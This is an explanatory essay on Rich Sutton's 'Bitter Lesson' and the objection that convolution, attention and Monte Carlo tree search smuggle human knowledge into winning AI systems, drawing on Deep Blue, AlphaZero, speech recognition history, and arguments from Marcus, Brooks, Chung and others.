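# The objection that the Bitter Lesson undermines itself because architectures encode human knowledge

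## What Sutton's essay says about building in human knowledge

The bitter lesson is a thesis about the history of artificial intelligence, that general methods which exploit growing amounts of computation end up beating methods that rely on what people know about a subject. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, named it in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, dated 13 March 2019. Critics often reply that the thesis refutes itself because the winning programs are full of human ideas, such as convolution in image recognition, attention in language models, and Monte Carlo tree search in board games. The strength of this objection depends on what Sutton told researchers to leave out.

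A neural network computes its output through many layers of simple arithmetic, using numbers called weights that are adjusted during training. The *architecture* is the fixed layout of the computations, which a designer chooses before training. An *inductive bias*, or prior, is any assumption in place before training that makes a learner prefer some solutions to others. Every architecture has some inductive bias, because every layout makes some solutions easier to reach than others. *Domain knowledge* is what people know about a particular subject, such as the value of a rook in chess. A *general method* is a procedure that works across many subjects and improves with more computation.

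Inductive bias and domain knowledge overlap but are different. A bonus for a rook on a central file is an inductive bias that comes from chess players, while a penalty on large weights, common in training procedures, is an inductive bias that encodes no knowledge of any subject.

### The argument

Sutton sums up seventy years of research in a pattern of four steps:

1. Researchers try to build knowledge into their programs.
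2. This always helps in the short term, and it pleases the researcher.
3. Over the longer run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold progress back.
4. The breakthrough comes from an opposing approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

In Sutton's view, search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit. Search means working through candidate moves or solutions by machine, and learning means setting a program's weights from data or experience. With twice the computing power, a chess program can look at twice as many positions and a learning program can play twice as many practice games, but a hand-written rule about rooks doesn't improve.

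The pattern arises because the price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. In *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, Huang, Baker and Reddy put Moore's law at a doubling of computation for a given cost every 12 to 18 months. At the slower rate, computation grows fourfold over a three-year research project, and a clever piece of expert knowledge may well help more than that. Over twenty years, computation grows about ten-thousandfold. Sutton complains that most researchers work as if computation were constant, in which case human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a program.

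Cheap computation does not by itself make expert knowledge harmful. If a chess master's shortcut makes a program ten times as efficient, it could in principle still do so on a machine ten thousand times as fast. Sutton therefore needs, and makes, the further claim that knowledge gets in the way of scaling. Sutton grants that building in knowledge and relying on computation are compatible in principle, but says they usually conflict in practice. Time spent on one is not spent on the other, researchers become attached to their choice, and knowledge-heavy methods grow complicated in ways that make them harder to scale. Only the last of these reasons concerns the programs themselves, rather than how researchers behave, so the argument would largely not apply to built-in structure that left a program simple and easy to scale.

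### What each example dropped and what it kept

Sutton starts with chess, where IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. He attributes the win to massive, deep search on special hardware. He describes the losers as researchers who had relied on human understanding of the game's special structure, and who complained that brute force was not how people played.

Michael Nielsen, a self-described outsider to the field, went back to the Deep Blue team's own account and found that the machine used chess knowledge as well as search. It searched up to roughly 200 million positions a second and judged them with roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from deep knowledge of chess, including expert analysis of games that its predecessors had lost. In Nielsen's example, a rook has a pawn in front of it that could capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue gave the rook about half the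 value of an unblocked file, and the team called this feature critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Deep Blue's engineers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), list a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games among the reasons for the win, alongside the search chip and the parallel hardware.

So Deep Blue used an enormous amount of what chess players know, but not as a substitute for massive search. Nielsen calls it a hybrid, which seems right, and guesses (admitting to having no evidence) that it would have trounced a pure self-play program in 1997. Nielsen also complains, more broadly, that "ultimately", in Sutton's claim about what wins, could mean five years or a hundred. Deep Blue on its own is rather weak support for the lesson.

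A much cleaner case came twenty years later with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). It learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, starting with random moves. It had no hand-written evaluation function and no human games to copy. In 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program with many handcrafted features, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest. It examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so it did not win by searching more positions. Much of the computation had gone into training, where 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated the practice games. The designers still supplied the rules of chess, an input laid out like the board, a neural network of the kind that had worked for Go, and a general-purpose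 tree search.

Sutton writes that people put enormous effort into using human knowledge to avoid search in Go, and that all of it proved irrelevant or worse once search ran at scale. He also gives self-play part of the credit. Successive Go programs used less human knowledge. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 still relied on handcrafted features and records of human games. AlphaGo Zero used neither, but its designers still exploited the fact that the rules of Go stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected. They trained it on eight versions of each position and randomly rotated or reflected the board during search. AlphaZero did not use this symmetry, because chess and shogi lack it, and it still won by 60 games to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. The two programs also differed in other ways, including how they updated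 their networks, so the score doesn't measure how much the symmetry helped.

Silver and colleagues acknowledge the human knowledge that remained. They explain that Go suits a convolutional network because its rules are the same all over the board and depend on which points are adjacent. Chess arguably fits less well, because a pawn may advance two squares only from its starting rank and a queen can cross the board in one move. AlphaZero still won at chess with the same network architecture. The only setting the designers adjusted for each game was the amount of random noise that made it explore.

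Sutton's speech recognition example is a competition that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. In 1971, a study group led by Allen Newell had recommended that researchers use many more sources of knowledge, at six levels from acoustics to meaning. Hearsay, a Carnegie Mellon University system, took a similar approach, with semi-independent modules that each had their own area of expertise. The rival approach, the hidden Markov model, treats speech as a sequence of hidden states that each produce a bit of observable sound, and estimates the probabilities from recordings. James and Janet Baker built Dragon on this principle in 1974, according to the Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*. Another such system, Harpy, won the DARPA challenge to recognise 1,000 words by 1976.

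The separate expert modules went, and so in time did the step of cutting speech into labelled phonetic segments. But a hidden Markov model has plenty of structure of its own. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Hidden Markov Models*, spell out its two simplifying assumptions, with q for the hidden states and o for the observations:

- P(qᵢ | q₁ … qᵢ₋₁) = P(qᵢ | qᵢ₋₁): the next state depends only on the current one.
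- P(oᵢ | all states and all other observations) = P(oᵢ | qᵢ): each observation depends only on the state that produced it.

These are strong inductive biases. Designers also had to decide what the hidden states stood for. Huang, Baker and Reddy recount that they brought back Newell's levels, nested inside one another as a single very large Markov process. Engineers also continued to design the sound features by hand, modeling some of them on human hearing.

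The Markov assumption hardly encoded linguistic knowledge, however, since linguists knew that no finite-state grammar could represent a natural language. AI experts also doubted that so simple a model could represent the higher levels of knowledge. Huang, Baker and Reddy answer that the model is an approximation and assumes nothing about language itself. Speech is therefore an awkward example for both sides, because people chose the winning structure, but it looked wrong to language experts. When deep networks arrived, researchers returned to more basic inputs such as spectrograms, though the hybrid systems of the time still used Markov states as the categories for the network to recognise.

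Early computer vision researchers conceived of seeing as searching for edges or generalized cylinders (solid shapes swept out along an axis), or in terms of SIFT features, a hand-designed description of small image patches. Sutton writes that all of this has been discarded, and that modern networks "use only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Invariance means that a certain change to the input, such as a small shift, doesn't change the answer. Nielsen would add pooling, which merges neighbouring outputs into one, and notes that people often trace such ideas to research on the visual cortex of mammals. Even in Sutton's summary, then, the more successful networks kept some structure that people designed.

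### The sentences in dispute

Much of the objection's force comes from the way that remark about convolution seems to conflict with the last paragraph of the essay, where Sutton calls the contents of minds irredeemably complex and tells researchers to stop looking for "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". These are part of the outside world, and "they are not what should be built in, as their complexity is endless". Researchers should instead "build in only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity". A meta-method is a built-in procedure for finding knowledge, as opposed to the knowledge itself. On this view, good approximations of the world are still necessary, but the methods should find them. Convolution is on its face a simple way to think about space, and Sutton does not reconcile the two passages.

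Of the three designs that critics bring up, Sutton names only convolution, and he mentions it approvingly. He does not mention attention, an operation in which each element of the input takes a weighted mix of the others, although language models were already using it in 2019. He refers to search in general but does not name Monte Carlo tree search.

Sutton allows researchers to build some things in, since he asks them to build the meta-methods. His historical claims are also matters of degree. He writes that deep learning relies "even less" on human knowledge than the statistical methods before it. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates a "hard" reading of the lesson, on which scale is all anyone needs, from a "soft" one, on which approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches that rely on computation. The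 four-step pattern is close to the soft reading. In his closing advice, Sutton goes further by telling researchers what to do next, but he stops well short of the hard reading. A program with a carefully designed architecture contradicts the hard reading, but to use it against the soft reading, a critic would have to show that the design is the kind of human knowledge that has historically lost to computation.

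### Sutton's view in 2025

Large language models raise the question again because they learn from text that people wrote. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview that Rogers dates to 26 September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that people cite the essay to justify scaling up these models, while Sutton doubts that the models follow the lesson. Sutton replied that they are "clearly a way of using massive computation" but also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson. The human knowledge at issue here comes from the training data, not from attention. Rogers thinks the analogy with games fails here, because a program can generate its own games, whereas a model of human knowledge has to get that knowledge from people.

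Patel then asked whether one could start from a language model and let it learn from experience afterwards. Sutton answered that one always could, and that starting with human knowledge doesn't have to be bad. In practice, he said, it always has been, because people get locked into it. He described this psychological explanation as speculation, so this part of his case depends on the track record.

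Sutton comes closer to the critics' point elsewhere in the interview. When a network generalises well, meaning that what it learned in one situation helps in others, he credits people: "The researchers did it." He says they try different things until they settle on a representation that transfers. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights to reduce error, will solve the problems it is given, but nothing in it makes the solutions generalise well. This is a large concession to human design, though Sutton regards the reliance on researchers as a gap in the field, which has very few automated techniques for improving generalisation and, in his view, uses none of them in modern deep learning.

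Sutton remained confident about the historical record. Researchers once called search and learning "weak methods" because they used only general principles, and called systems that contained human knowledge "strong". Sutton told Patel that the weak methods have "totally won". But when Patel asked whether the lesson would still hold after the arrival of millions of AI researchers, Sutton described it as an empirical observation about one seventy-year period, which need not apply to the next seventy years.

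## The objection, and what convolution, attention and tree search build in

Every program on the winning side of Sutton's history had a design that somebody thought up. Critics turn this into an argument against the lesson, which runs roughly as follows:

1. According to the bitter lesson, programs built on human knowledge eventually lose to programs built on general methods and computation.
2. The winning programs depended on convolution, attention or Monte Carlo tree search.
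3. Those designs are human knowledge, because people worked them out from what they knew about images, language and games.
4. The winning programs were therefore built on human knowledge.
5. So the evidence for the lesson is really evidence against it.

Premise 2 is hardly in doubt. Premise 3 is easier to dispute, because "human knowledge" has to mean the same thing there as in premise 1, where it covers things like the value of a rook on a blocked file. The argument works if a network layer contains knowledge of that kind. But if the layer counts as knowledge only because a person invented it, then so does every computer program, including the search and learning methods that Sutton recommends.

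That is the strong version of the objection, which holds that the lesson refutes itself. A weaker version holds that every learner has to start with some built-in knowledge, so researchers should ask which knowledge to build in. Someone who holds the weaker version can agree that handcrafted chess features lost, and disagree with Sutton mostly about his advice for the future.

### Where the objection comes from

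The argument is older than the essay. DeepMind had described AlphaGo Zero as learning Go "tabula rasa", from a blank slate, and in January 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus disputed this. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes cognition as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would set r and k to zero and keep a to a minimum, such as a rule for adjusting weights after a reward. By Marcus's count, AlphaGo Zero had plenty of a, r and k. The tree search contributed to a and r, the rules and board layout contributed to r, and the handling of Go's symmetries contributed to a and arguably k.

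Unlike premise 3, the formula separates algorithms from knowledge. But Marcus doesn't keep to this distinction later in the paper, where he describes tree search and convolution together as "the right knowledge" for board games.

To show that the built-in parts mattered, Marcus compares AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which had no game rules, no tree search and no representation of the game beyond the pixels, the score and the joystick moves. Marcus suspects that DeepMind tried this system on Go, failed, and didn't report it. If the Atari system could not have mastered Go, some of AlphaGo Zero's strength must have come from the extra structure. This is plausible, but it is a guess about an experiment nobody had published. Marcus calls it indisputable that DeepMind had removed less human knowledge than it professed, but admits that nobody had systematically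 searched for the kinds of built-in knowledge that help across many problems.

Six days after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied with *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019). He says that Sutton is wrong, and his first reason is convolution, which people designed to recognize an object wherever it appears in a picture. Most machine learning problems also still needed a person to design a suitable network and training regime. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to say that AI succeeds without people when they are putting their intelligence into the algorithms "in a different place and form". Even for the special chips that run trained networks more efficiently, engineers have to work out which shortcuts leave the results unchanged.

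Brooks comes closest to the strong version, but his conclusion is about "human ingenuity", which is much broader than knowledge of a subject. Designing a faster chip takes ingenuity but gives a program no knowledge of chess. Brooks proposes replacing the lesson with the principle that researchers should count the total cost of a solution, including human work and electricity. Sutton could accept most of that and still hold that handcrafted knowledge of the subject loses.

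*The 'Bitter Lesson' is Wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for the weak version. It criticizes researchers for abandoning useful techniques as soon as scaling catches up with them, when they could do better by combining the two. One example is quicksort, a standard sorting method that is faster than simpler methods on long lists. Programmers usually switch to a simpler method for the short lists quicksort produces along the way, and the hybrid is faster than pure quicksort at any size. The post presents AlphaGo, which combines tree search with trained judgement, as a similar success.

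Quicksort is a good example of an addition that never gets in the way of scaling, but Sutton claims only that knowledge and computation usually conflict. The post's other example is weaker because it rests on one person's opinion of their own work on a handful of songs. The writer, who at first knew hardly any Korean, translated some Korean songs by thinking about grammar and what a singer would be likely to mean, and judged the results far better than Google Translate's.

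Physics offers better support for the weak version. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some problems, such as lattice field theory (the simulation of quantum fields on a grid), are close to hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable once the network has the right symmetries built in. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and suggested that the bitter lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. For example, a chess master can't write down exactly what makes a position good, the way a physicist can write down a symmetry.

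### Convolution

Suppose one layer of a network turns a 32×32 grid of numbers, such as a small greyscale image, into another 32×32 grid. Not counting biases (constants that a layer adds to its outputs), a fully connected layer has 1,048,576 weights, one for each pairing of the 1,024 inputs with the 1,024 outputs, while a convolutional layer with a single 3×3 filter has nine.

Two assumptions produce this saving. The first is locality, meaning that each output depends only on the 3×3 patch of inputs around it. Locality alone would leave nine weights for each output, or 9,216 in total. The second is weight sharing, meaning that the layer uses the same nine weights at every position. The output at row i and column j is

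y(i, j) = Σ w(a, b) · x(i + a, j + b)

where x is the input, w holds the nine weights, and the sum runs over a and b, which each take the values −1, 0 and 1. The weights don't depend on i or j. If a cat moves three pixels to the right in the input, the layer's response to the cat therefore moves three pixels to the right as well, except near the edges. This property is *translation equivariance*. Brooks and Marcus speak of translation invariance, where the answer doesn't change at all, but a network needs a further step for that, such as averaging the responses over the whole grid.

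Convolution therefore builds in two assumptions about the world: that neighbouring points are more closely related than distant ones, and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Both are roughly true of photographs and would be false of a spreadsheet whose columns are in arbitrary order. These assumptions are real knowledge that people put there, but they are very general. They don't include edges, cylinders or cats, because training sets the filter's nine weights, which determine what it responds to. Silver and colleagues point out that both assumptions also fit a Go board fairly well.

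The reasons Yann LeCun gave for developing convolutional networks favour the critics. Marcus quotes a 1989 paper in which LeCun argued that a system can't generalise well on real problems without some prior knowledge of the task, and concluded that generalisation improves as more knowledge is built in. But in a 2017 debate, after Marcus had listed ten things that AI systems might need to have built in, including objects, causality and translation invariance, LeCun replied that none of them had to be.

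How much convolution helps is a separate question from whether it is knowledge. Brooks thought that making a network learn translation invariance for itself would increase the computation required by "many orders of magnitude". Marcus would have been astonished if DeepMind could build an equally good Go program, with comparable training time, without convolution or something that did similar work. Neither offered measurements, and both predictions concern the amount of computation needed rather than what is possible. Sutton expects cheaper computation to meet that need. Brooks answers that Moore's law is slowing, with some computer architects reporting that the doubling time for a single chip was stretching from one year towards twenty. Nielsen also expects a slowdown, but guesses that the computing power available at a given price could still grow by a factor of a million or more over the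 next few decades. If so, needing several orders of magnitude more computation would only delay the more general method.

### Attention

A convolutional filter combines values from the same neighbouring positions whatever the image contains. This is awkward for language, because the word that determines what "it" refers to may be two words back or two hundred. Attention, the central operation in the transformer architecture behind modern language models, uses the content to determine how much weight to give each position.

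The network represents each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word) as a list of numbers. It multiplies this list by three learned tables of weights to get three new lists, a query, a key and a value. The query represents what the word is looking for, the key what it offers to others, and the value what it passes on. With the queries, keys and values of all the words stacked as the rows of three matrices, Q, K and V, the operation is

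softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key, which gives one score for each pair of words. Longer queries and keys tend to produce larger scores, so dividing by √d, where d is their length, keeps the scores in a range where training works well. Softmax then turns each word's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, if a word's scores for three words are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying by V gives each word a mixture of the words' values in those proportions.

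The designer has specified that elements interact by pairwise comparison, that the result is a weighted average, and that the three tables of weights are the same at every position. Training determines what is in the tables, and so which elements matter to which. The formula does not encode that verbs have subjects or that pronouns refer back to nouns. Attention shares weights across positions, as convolution does, but is not limited to nearby elements, so the first word of a text can affect the result for the last as easily as a neighbouring word can. This requires more computation, since a text of 1,000 words needs a million scores.

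Attention in this basic form also does not account for word order. Rearranging the input words only rearranges the outputs in the same way, so "bites" would get the same output in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Designers therefore add position information separately, for example by adding a different list of numbers to the word at each position, or by adjusting the scores according to how far apart two words are. Many language models also stop each word from drawing on later ones, which gives the network some indirect information about order.

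So people do build in the fact that a text is a sequence, and they chose attention partly because distant words can matter to each other. This is very little knowledge of language, and a linguist from the 1970s would have learned almost nothing about English from the formula for attention. Attention is good evidence that winning programs have a carefully chosen architecture, but only weak evidence that they contain expert knowledge of the subject.

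### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search chooses a move by growing a tree of possible continuations, one simulated line of play at a time. In AlphaZero each simulation has four steps:

1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows the highest-scoring move at each point until it reaches a position that it hasn't yet examined.
2. Expansion: it adds this position to the tree, with the legal moves as new branches.
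3. Evaluation: the neural network estimates how likely each move is to be worth playing, and what the result of the game will be, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Older programs usually played random moves to the end of the game instead.
4. Backup: the program passes the estimated result back along the path, updating the average value and the visit count of every move on it.

The score in the selection step is

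Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability that the network gave it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of times the search has tried any move from that position. The constant c controls how much the search explores. Suppose that c = 1 and N = 10. Move A has a high average and the search has tried it often (Q = 0.5, P = 0.2, n = 9), so it scores 0.56. Move B has a lower average, but the network gave it a higher probability and the search has tried it only once (Q = 0.3, P = 0.6, n = 1). It scores 1.25, so the search tries B next. If every further visit to B returned a value of 0.1, B's score would fall below A's after four more visits, and the search would go back to A.

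During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move, then picked a move with probability proportional to its visit count. The network learned to predict these probabilities and the game's final result, so the next search would start with better guesses. Much of AlphaZero's chess knowledge came from this loop.

The search makes strong assumptions. It needs a perfect simulator of the game, and this version suits games in which two players take turns, one side's gain is the other's loss, and nothing is hidden. Marcus notes that DeepStack, a successful poker program of the time, needed different built-in structures because poker players can't see each other's cards. But the search includes no knowledge of what makes a chess move good.

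Chess programmers did not recommend the Monte Carlo tree search that AlphaZero used. The strongest chess programs had used alpha-beta search for at least forty years. Alpha-beta assumes best play by both sides and skips any line that it can prove to be worse than one already found. Silver and colleagues report that earlier chess programs with Monte Carlo tree search were much weaker, and that many people believed alpha-beta to be inherently superior for chess. They suggest that Monte Carlo tree search suited AlphaZero because it averages over many positions, so the network's errors tend to cancel out, whereas alpha-beta can carry the single worst error to the top of the tree. If so, Monte Carlo tree search won because it worked well with a learned evaluation, which is knowledge about algorithms.

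### What DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Marcus and DeepMind largely agree about which parts the designers supplied, but disagree about which of those parts count as knowledge of the game. Silver and colleagues' list of all the domain knowledge in AlphaZero is shorter than Marcus's inventory.

| Built-in part | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | On DeepMind's list for AlphaZero? |
|---|---|---|---|
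| Rules of the game | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Input laid out like the board | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Convolutional network | Yes | Yes | Only its match to the board's grid |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rotations and reflections of the Go board | Yes | No | No |

AlphaZero used the rules to keep its play legal, work out the position after each simulated move, recognise the end of a game and score it. The rules also shaped the network's input and output. For chess, the input included whether castling was still legal and how often a position had been repeated. The output was a stack of 73 boards of 8×8 squares, with 56 for moves in straight lines and diagonals, eight for knight moves and nine for promoting a pawn to a piece other than a queen. The remaining items on the list, both minor, are the typical number of legal moves, which set the amount of random exploration, and the typical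 length of a game, which determined when to stop a long one and call it a draw.

DeepMind tested one of these parts by replacing the stack of boards with a plain list of moves for chess and shogi. Training was slightly slower, and the final strength was almost identical. At least in this case, the built-in knowledge of how pieces move made little difference, as Sutton would predict.

Marcus gives more weight to the symmetries, and presumes that people used their own knowledge of the games when they kept the symmetries for Go and left them out for chess. This fairly describes AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaZero did not use the symmetries even in Go, so its designers were not choosing the helpful ones for each game.

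Marcus also observes that most of AlphaGo Zero's seventeen authors knew Go well, and that one of them, Fan Hui, had been European champion. This doesn't show that their expertise ended up in the program. A better point is that each copy of AlphaZero could play only one game on one size of board. Programmers had to supply the rules, whereas people can learn the rules of a new game themselves. The rules are the clearest case on either list of knowledge about a particular subject, and they are not one of the three designs that critics usually mention.

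### Knowledge in the training data

Brooks also uses the phrase "sleight of hand" for a second argument, about data. Image networks in 2019 lacked colour constancy, the human ability to see a red sign as red in different kinds of light. Brooks blames this for a well-known failure, in which a network read a stop sign with some tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. In Brooks's view, people who collected and labelled more pictures to fix the problem would be building in knowledge just as much as an engineer who programmed colour constancy directly.

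Rogers develops this argument for language models, and calls the training data a "loophole" in the lesson. Sutton warns researchers against building in their own knowledge of the subject, but doesn't discuss knowledge that a program gets from text other people wrote. Rogers adds that researchers now select training data to raise scores on chosen benchmarks. She compares this to the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand, except that hundreds of examples now replace each rule. She doesn't think model-generated text closes the loophole, because it can teach a model the form of a summary or of a question and answer, but the facts still have to come from people. She limits the claim to subjects in which human knowledge is a large part of what the program has to model, as opposed to physics or abstract logic. The limit matters because a program can check a proof without human input,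 much as it can score a game of Go.

The objection about data is different from the one about architecture. An architecture is in place before training starts and restricts what a network can easily learn, whereas the data supply what it does learn. AlphaZero is a counterexample to the objection about data because it used no human games, but the objection about architecture still applies because people designed its network and search. A language model with no designed structure, if anyone could build one, would avoid the objection about architecture but would still have learned nearly everything it knew from human writing. The two objections also need different experiments, since removing convolution or tree search would not show how much a model depends on human text.

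## Replies that separate general methods from domain knowledge

Defenders of the lesson mostly accept that people designed convolution, attention and tree search, but they deny that these designs are the kind of knowledge Sutton wants researchers to leave out. They distinguish general methods from domain knowledge in several ways, and convolution is much harder than tree search to defend as a general method.

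### Meta-methods and convolution

The quickest reply is that Sutton called for building in meta-methods, which people must first invent. A human invention in a successful program is therefore not a counterexample to the Bitter Lesson, as long as it is a way of finding knowledge and doesn't just contain it.

Monte Carlo tree search fits this description well, and attention fits fairly well because training determines which words use information from which others. Convolution fits badly because it doesn't find anything itself, and its weight sharing restricts what training can find. This restriction builds in a symmetry of space, which Sutton wants researchers to leave out.

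Sutton's remarks on convolution and symmetries can be read as consistent. He mentions convolution as part of a history, to show that the networks of 2019 used less hand-built vision than earlier programs did, while his warning about symmetries is advice on what to do next. On this reading, convolution is a remnant that researchers should expect to drop too, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong.

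Sutton supports his historical claim better than his advice to build in *only* meta-methods. One reason he gives for the advice is that space, objects and symmetries are endlessly complex. This is plausible for objects, since nobody could write down everything there is to know about chairs, but the shift symmetry in a convolutional layer takes one line to state. He also wants agents that can discover as people do, and thinks that building in human discoveries makes it harder to see how discovery works. That matters a great deal for research on discovery, but much less for building a network to recognise cats. The tension therefore doesn't refute his historical claim, but his advice is too strong.

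### What counts as domain knowledge

Another way to separate general methods from domain knowledge is by subject, counting a method as general if it works far beyond the problem at hand. Commenters on the LessWrong post that recommended combining scale with older techniques disagreed over whether AlphaZero used any insight into its domain.

The post's writer thought that AlphaZero relied on human insight. Programmers gave it the rules, a way to play and a search method, and the writer counted the choice between Monte Carlo search and a fixed-depth search as an insight. The writer thought even the choice between two ways of storing a list could be a minor insight. A critic replied that a domain insight applies only to one domain, like the advice to control the centre of a chessboard, whereas AlphaZero's tree search works for several games. The critic called the rules constraints and reserved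 "insight" for ideas about which moves to choose within them. The writer answered that the two overlap, because knowing that a certain path never leads to a reward is both a constraint and an insight.

An opening book, a stored table of recommended early moves that many chess programs use, is a good test of the two definitions. The critic counts the book as domain knowledge because it contains good chess moves and is useless in Go. The critic doesn't count Monte Carlo tree search, because a programmer can swap in the rules of Go and run the same search. The writer counts both as domain insights because each applies someone's understanding of the problem. But that definition doesn't distinguish Deep Blue's chess features from AlphaZero's general search, a distinction that any useful version of the lesson or the objection needs.

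The critic's definition also has a weakness, because it depends on where one domain ends and the next begins. AlphaZero's search suits turn-based games with no hidden information, which could be called a domain. The critic's side pointed out that related algorithms had learned Atari games and found ways to multiply matrices, and asked what domain would cover all of those. This is a fair answer, but it makes generality a matter of degree. An opening book works for one game, convolution works for photographs, Go boards and other grids, and tree search works for a wide range of problems that a program can simulate. The rules of chess are also a difficult case for the definition, since they are as specific to chess as an opening book is, but without them there would be no game to learn.

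Sutton needs only a difference of degree, because his historical claims compare methods that use more domain knowledge with methods that use less. By the end, the post's writer agreed that scale eventually passes any level a program reaches with the help of domain knowledge, and maintained only that the same knowledge would also improve the scaled-up program. The remaining dispute is about whether built-in knowledge keeps helping as computation grows, rather than about definitions.

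### Whether built-in structure limits scaling

Hyung Won Chung, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed an answer in a guest lecture for *Stanford CS25* in April 2024. He sketched performance against computation for methods with different amounts of built-in structure. A method with a lot of structure starts ahead and then levels off. A method with less structure hardly works at first but overtakes it as computation grows, and one with even less would need more computation still before it worked well. At any given level of computation, data and algorithms, the best amount of structure to add is therefore more than zero. But researchers add that structure as a shortcut because they lack computation, so they need to remove it later. Chung thinks they are bad at this, partly because they can publish a paper for adding a clever component but not for removing one.

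His main example comes from inside the transformer. The original version, built for tasks such as translation, had two stacks of layers, an encoder to read the input and a decoder to write the output. Models such as GPT-3 use a single stack for both. Chung identifies three assumptions in the older design:

- Input and output are different enough to need separate weights. This is natural for English and German, but in a chat the model's answer becomes part of the next input.
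- The decoder should draw only on the encoder's final layer. Chung suspects that this would be a bottleneck in a much deeper network, though he noticed no problem with 24 layers.
- Each input word should draw on the words after it as well as the words before it. Chung recalls that this added perhaps 20 points on a question-answering test in 2018. When his team later tried fine-tuning larger models both ways, it made little difference.

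One of Chung's own results shows how an assumption can help when it is true. His team used 1,832 academic tasks to train existing models to follow instructions. They spent nearly all their time on PaLM, a single-stack model, and about three days on T5, which had an encoder and a decoder, yet T5 improved more. Chung guesses that this was because the tasks had long inputs and short outputs, which suited a model with separate weights for inputs and outputs.

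This is an insider's account rather than a controlled study. Chung calls his evidence about the direction of attention "highly anecdotal", and the abstract on Stanford's *cs25 v4* (2024) page advertises a "highly-opinionated view". The amount of structure is also harder to measure than his graph implies. A model in which each word can draw only on earlier words has fewer possible connections than one in which it can draw on later ones too, so by one count the newer design is the more restricted. The newer design also had a practical advantage, because a chat program that looks both ways has to reprocess the whole conversation at every turn. The simplification kept attention and removed only parts of the design around it.

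*Re-reading The Bitter Lesson*, a 2026 blog post, sets three conditions for building human knowledge into a model. The knowledge must not stop the model from using more data or computation. The model must be able to override the knowledge as data accumulate. The knowledge should also come from fields where data are plentiful. Convolution fails the second condition because training cannot undo its weight sharing. Attention does better because training can concentrate it on neighbouring words or spread it over a whole text.

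The post makes an exception, at least for now, for subjects with scarce data, such as medical scans, stellar spectra and recordings of human movement. In *The FIL Hypothesis*, Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026) argue that a similar problem arises when checking solutions takes a lot of resources. A method that learns purely from data can need more rounds of checking than is practical. They studied the writing of kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and in their initial tests, using expert knowledge to narrow down the possible solutions worked better than data-driven approaches.

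A defender can answer that the data, or the cheaper checking, will come eventually. That answer doesn't work if a prior keeps its advantage as everything else grows. Researchers often describe improvement with scale by a power law,

error ≈ a · N^(−b)

where N is the amount of data, computation or weights. A prior that only lowers a gives a head start of a fixed proportion, while one that raises b is worth more the larger N gets. If b is 0.2, a tenfold increase in N cuts the error by 37 per cent, and if b is 0.3 it cuts the error by half.

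*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised models, cites an example from chemistry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh fitted scaling laws to neural force fields, networks that predict the forces on atoms. If a molecule rotates, the forces rotate with it, and some of the networks have this symmetry built in. The scaling exponent depended on the architecture, and the networks with the symmetry kept their advantage as scale grew. The symmetry is exact and well understood in this case, which helps. The review found no comparable measurement for models that handle such data through language.

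This result goes against Sutton's advice about symmetries, but the force fields pass Chung's test easily. The test therefore separates structure that limits scaling from structure that doesn't, rather than general methods from domain knowledge, because some knowledge of physics doesn't limit scaling. A defender who adopts the test also has to avoid circular reasoning, since structure that limits scaling will lose at scale more or less by definition. The lesson is informative because of its historical claim that the structure people supply usually turns out to limit scaling.

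### A claim about decades

Some defenders think critics are looking at too short a period. In July 2025, Hacker News readers discussed an article by Assaf Pinhasi in GavCo's thread, *"The Bitter Lesson" is wrong. Well sort of*. The reader rhaps0dy objected that Pinhasi was writing about building a single model for production now, while Sutton was writing about progress in AI overall. In rhaps0dy's view, hand-coded knowledge is essential for the production model but hasn't brought much long-term progress. Another reader, roadside_picnic, had repeatedly solved problems at work with simple models that beat neural networks, because there was too little data for a network to learn from. That experience is compatible with rhaps0dy's view. When *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) set off a similar discussion in August, one reader described the lesson as advice on how to spend a whole career.

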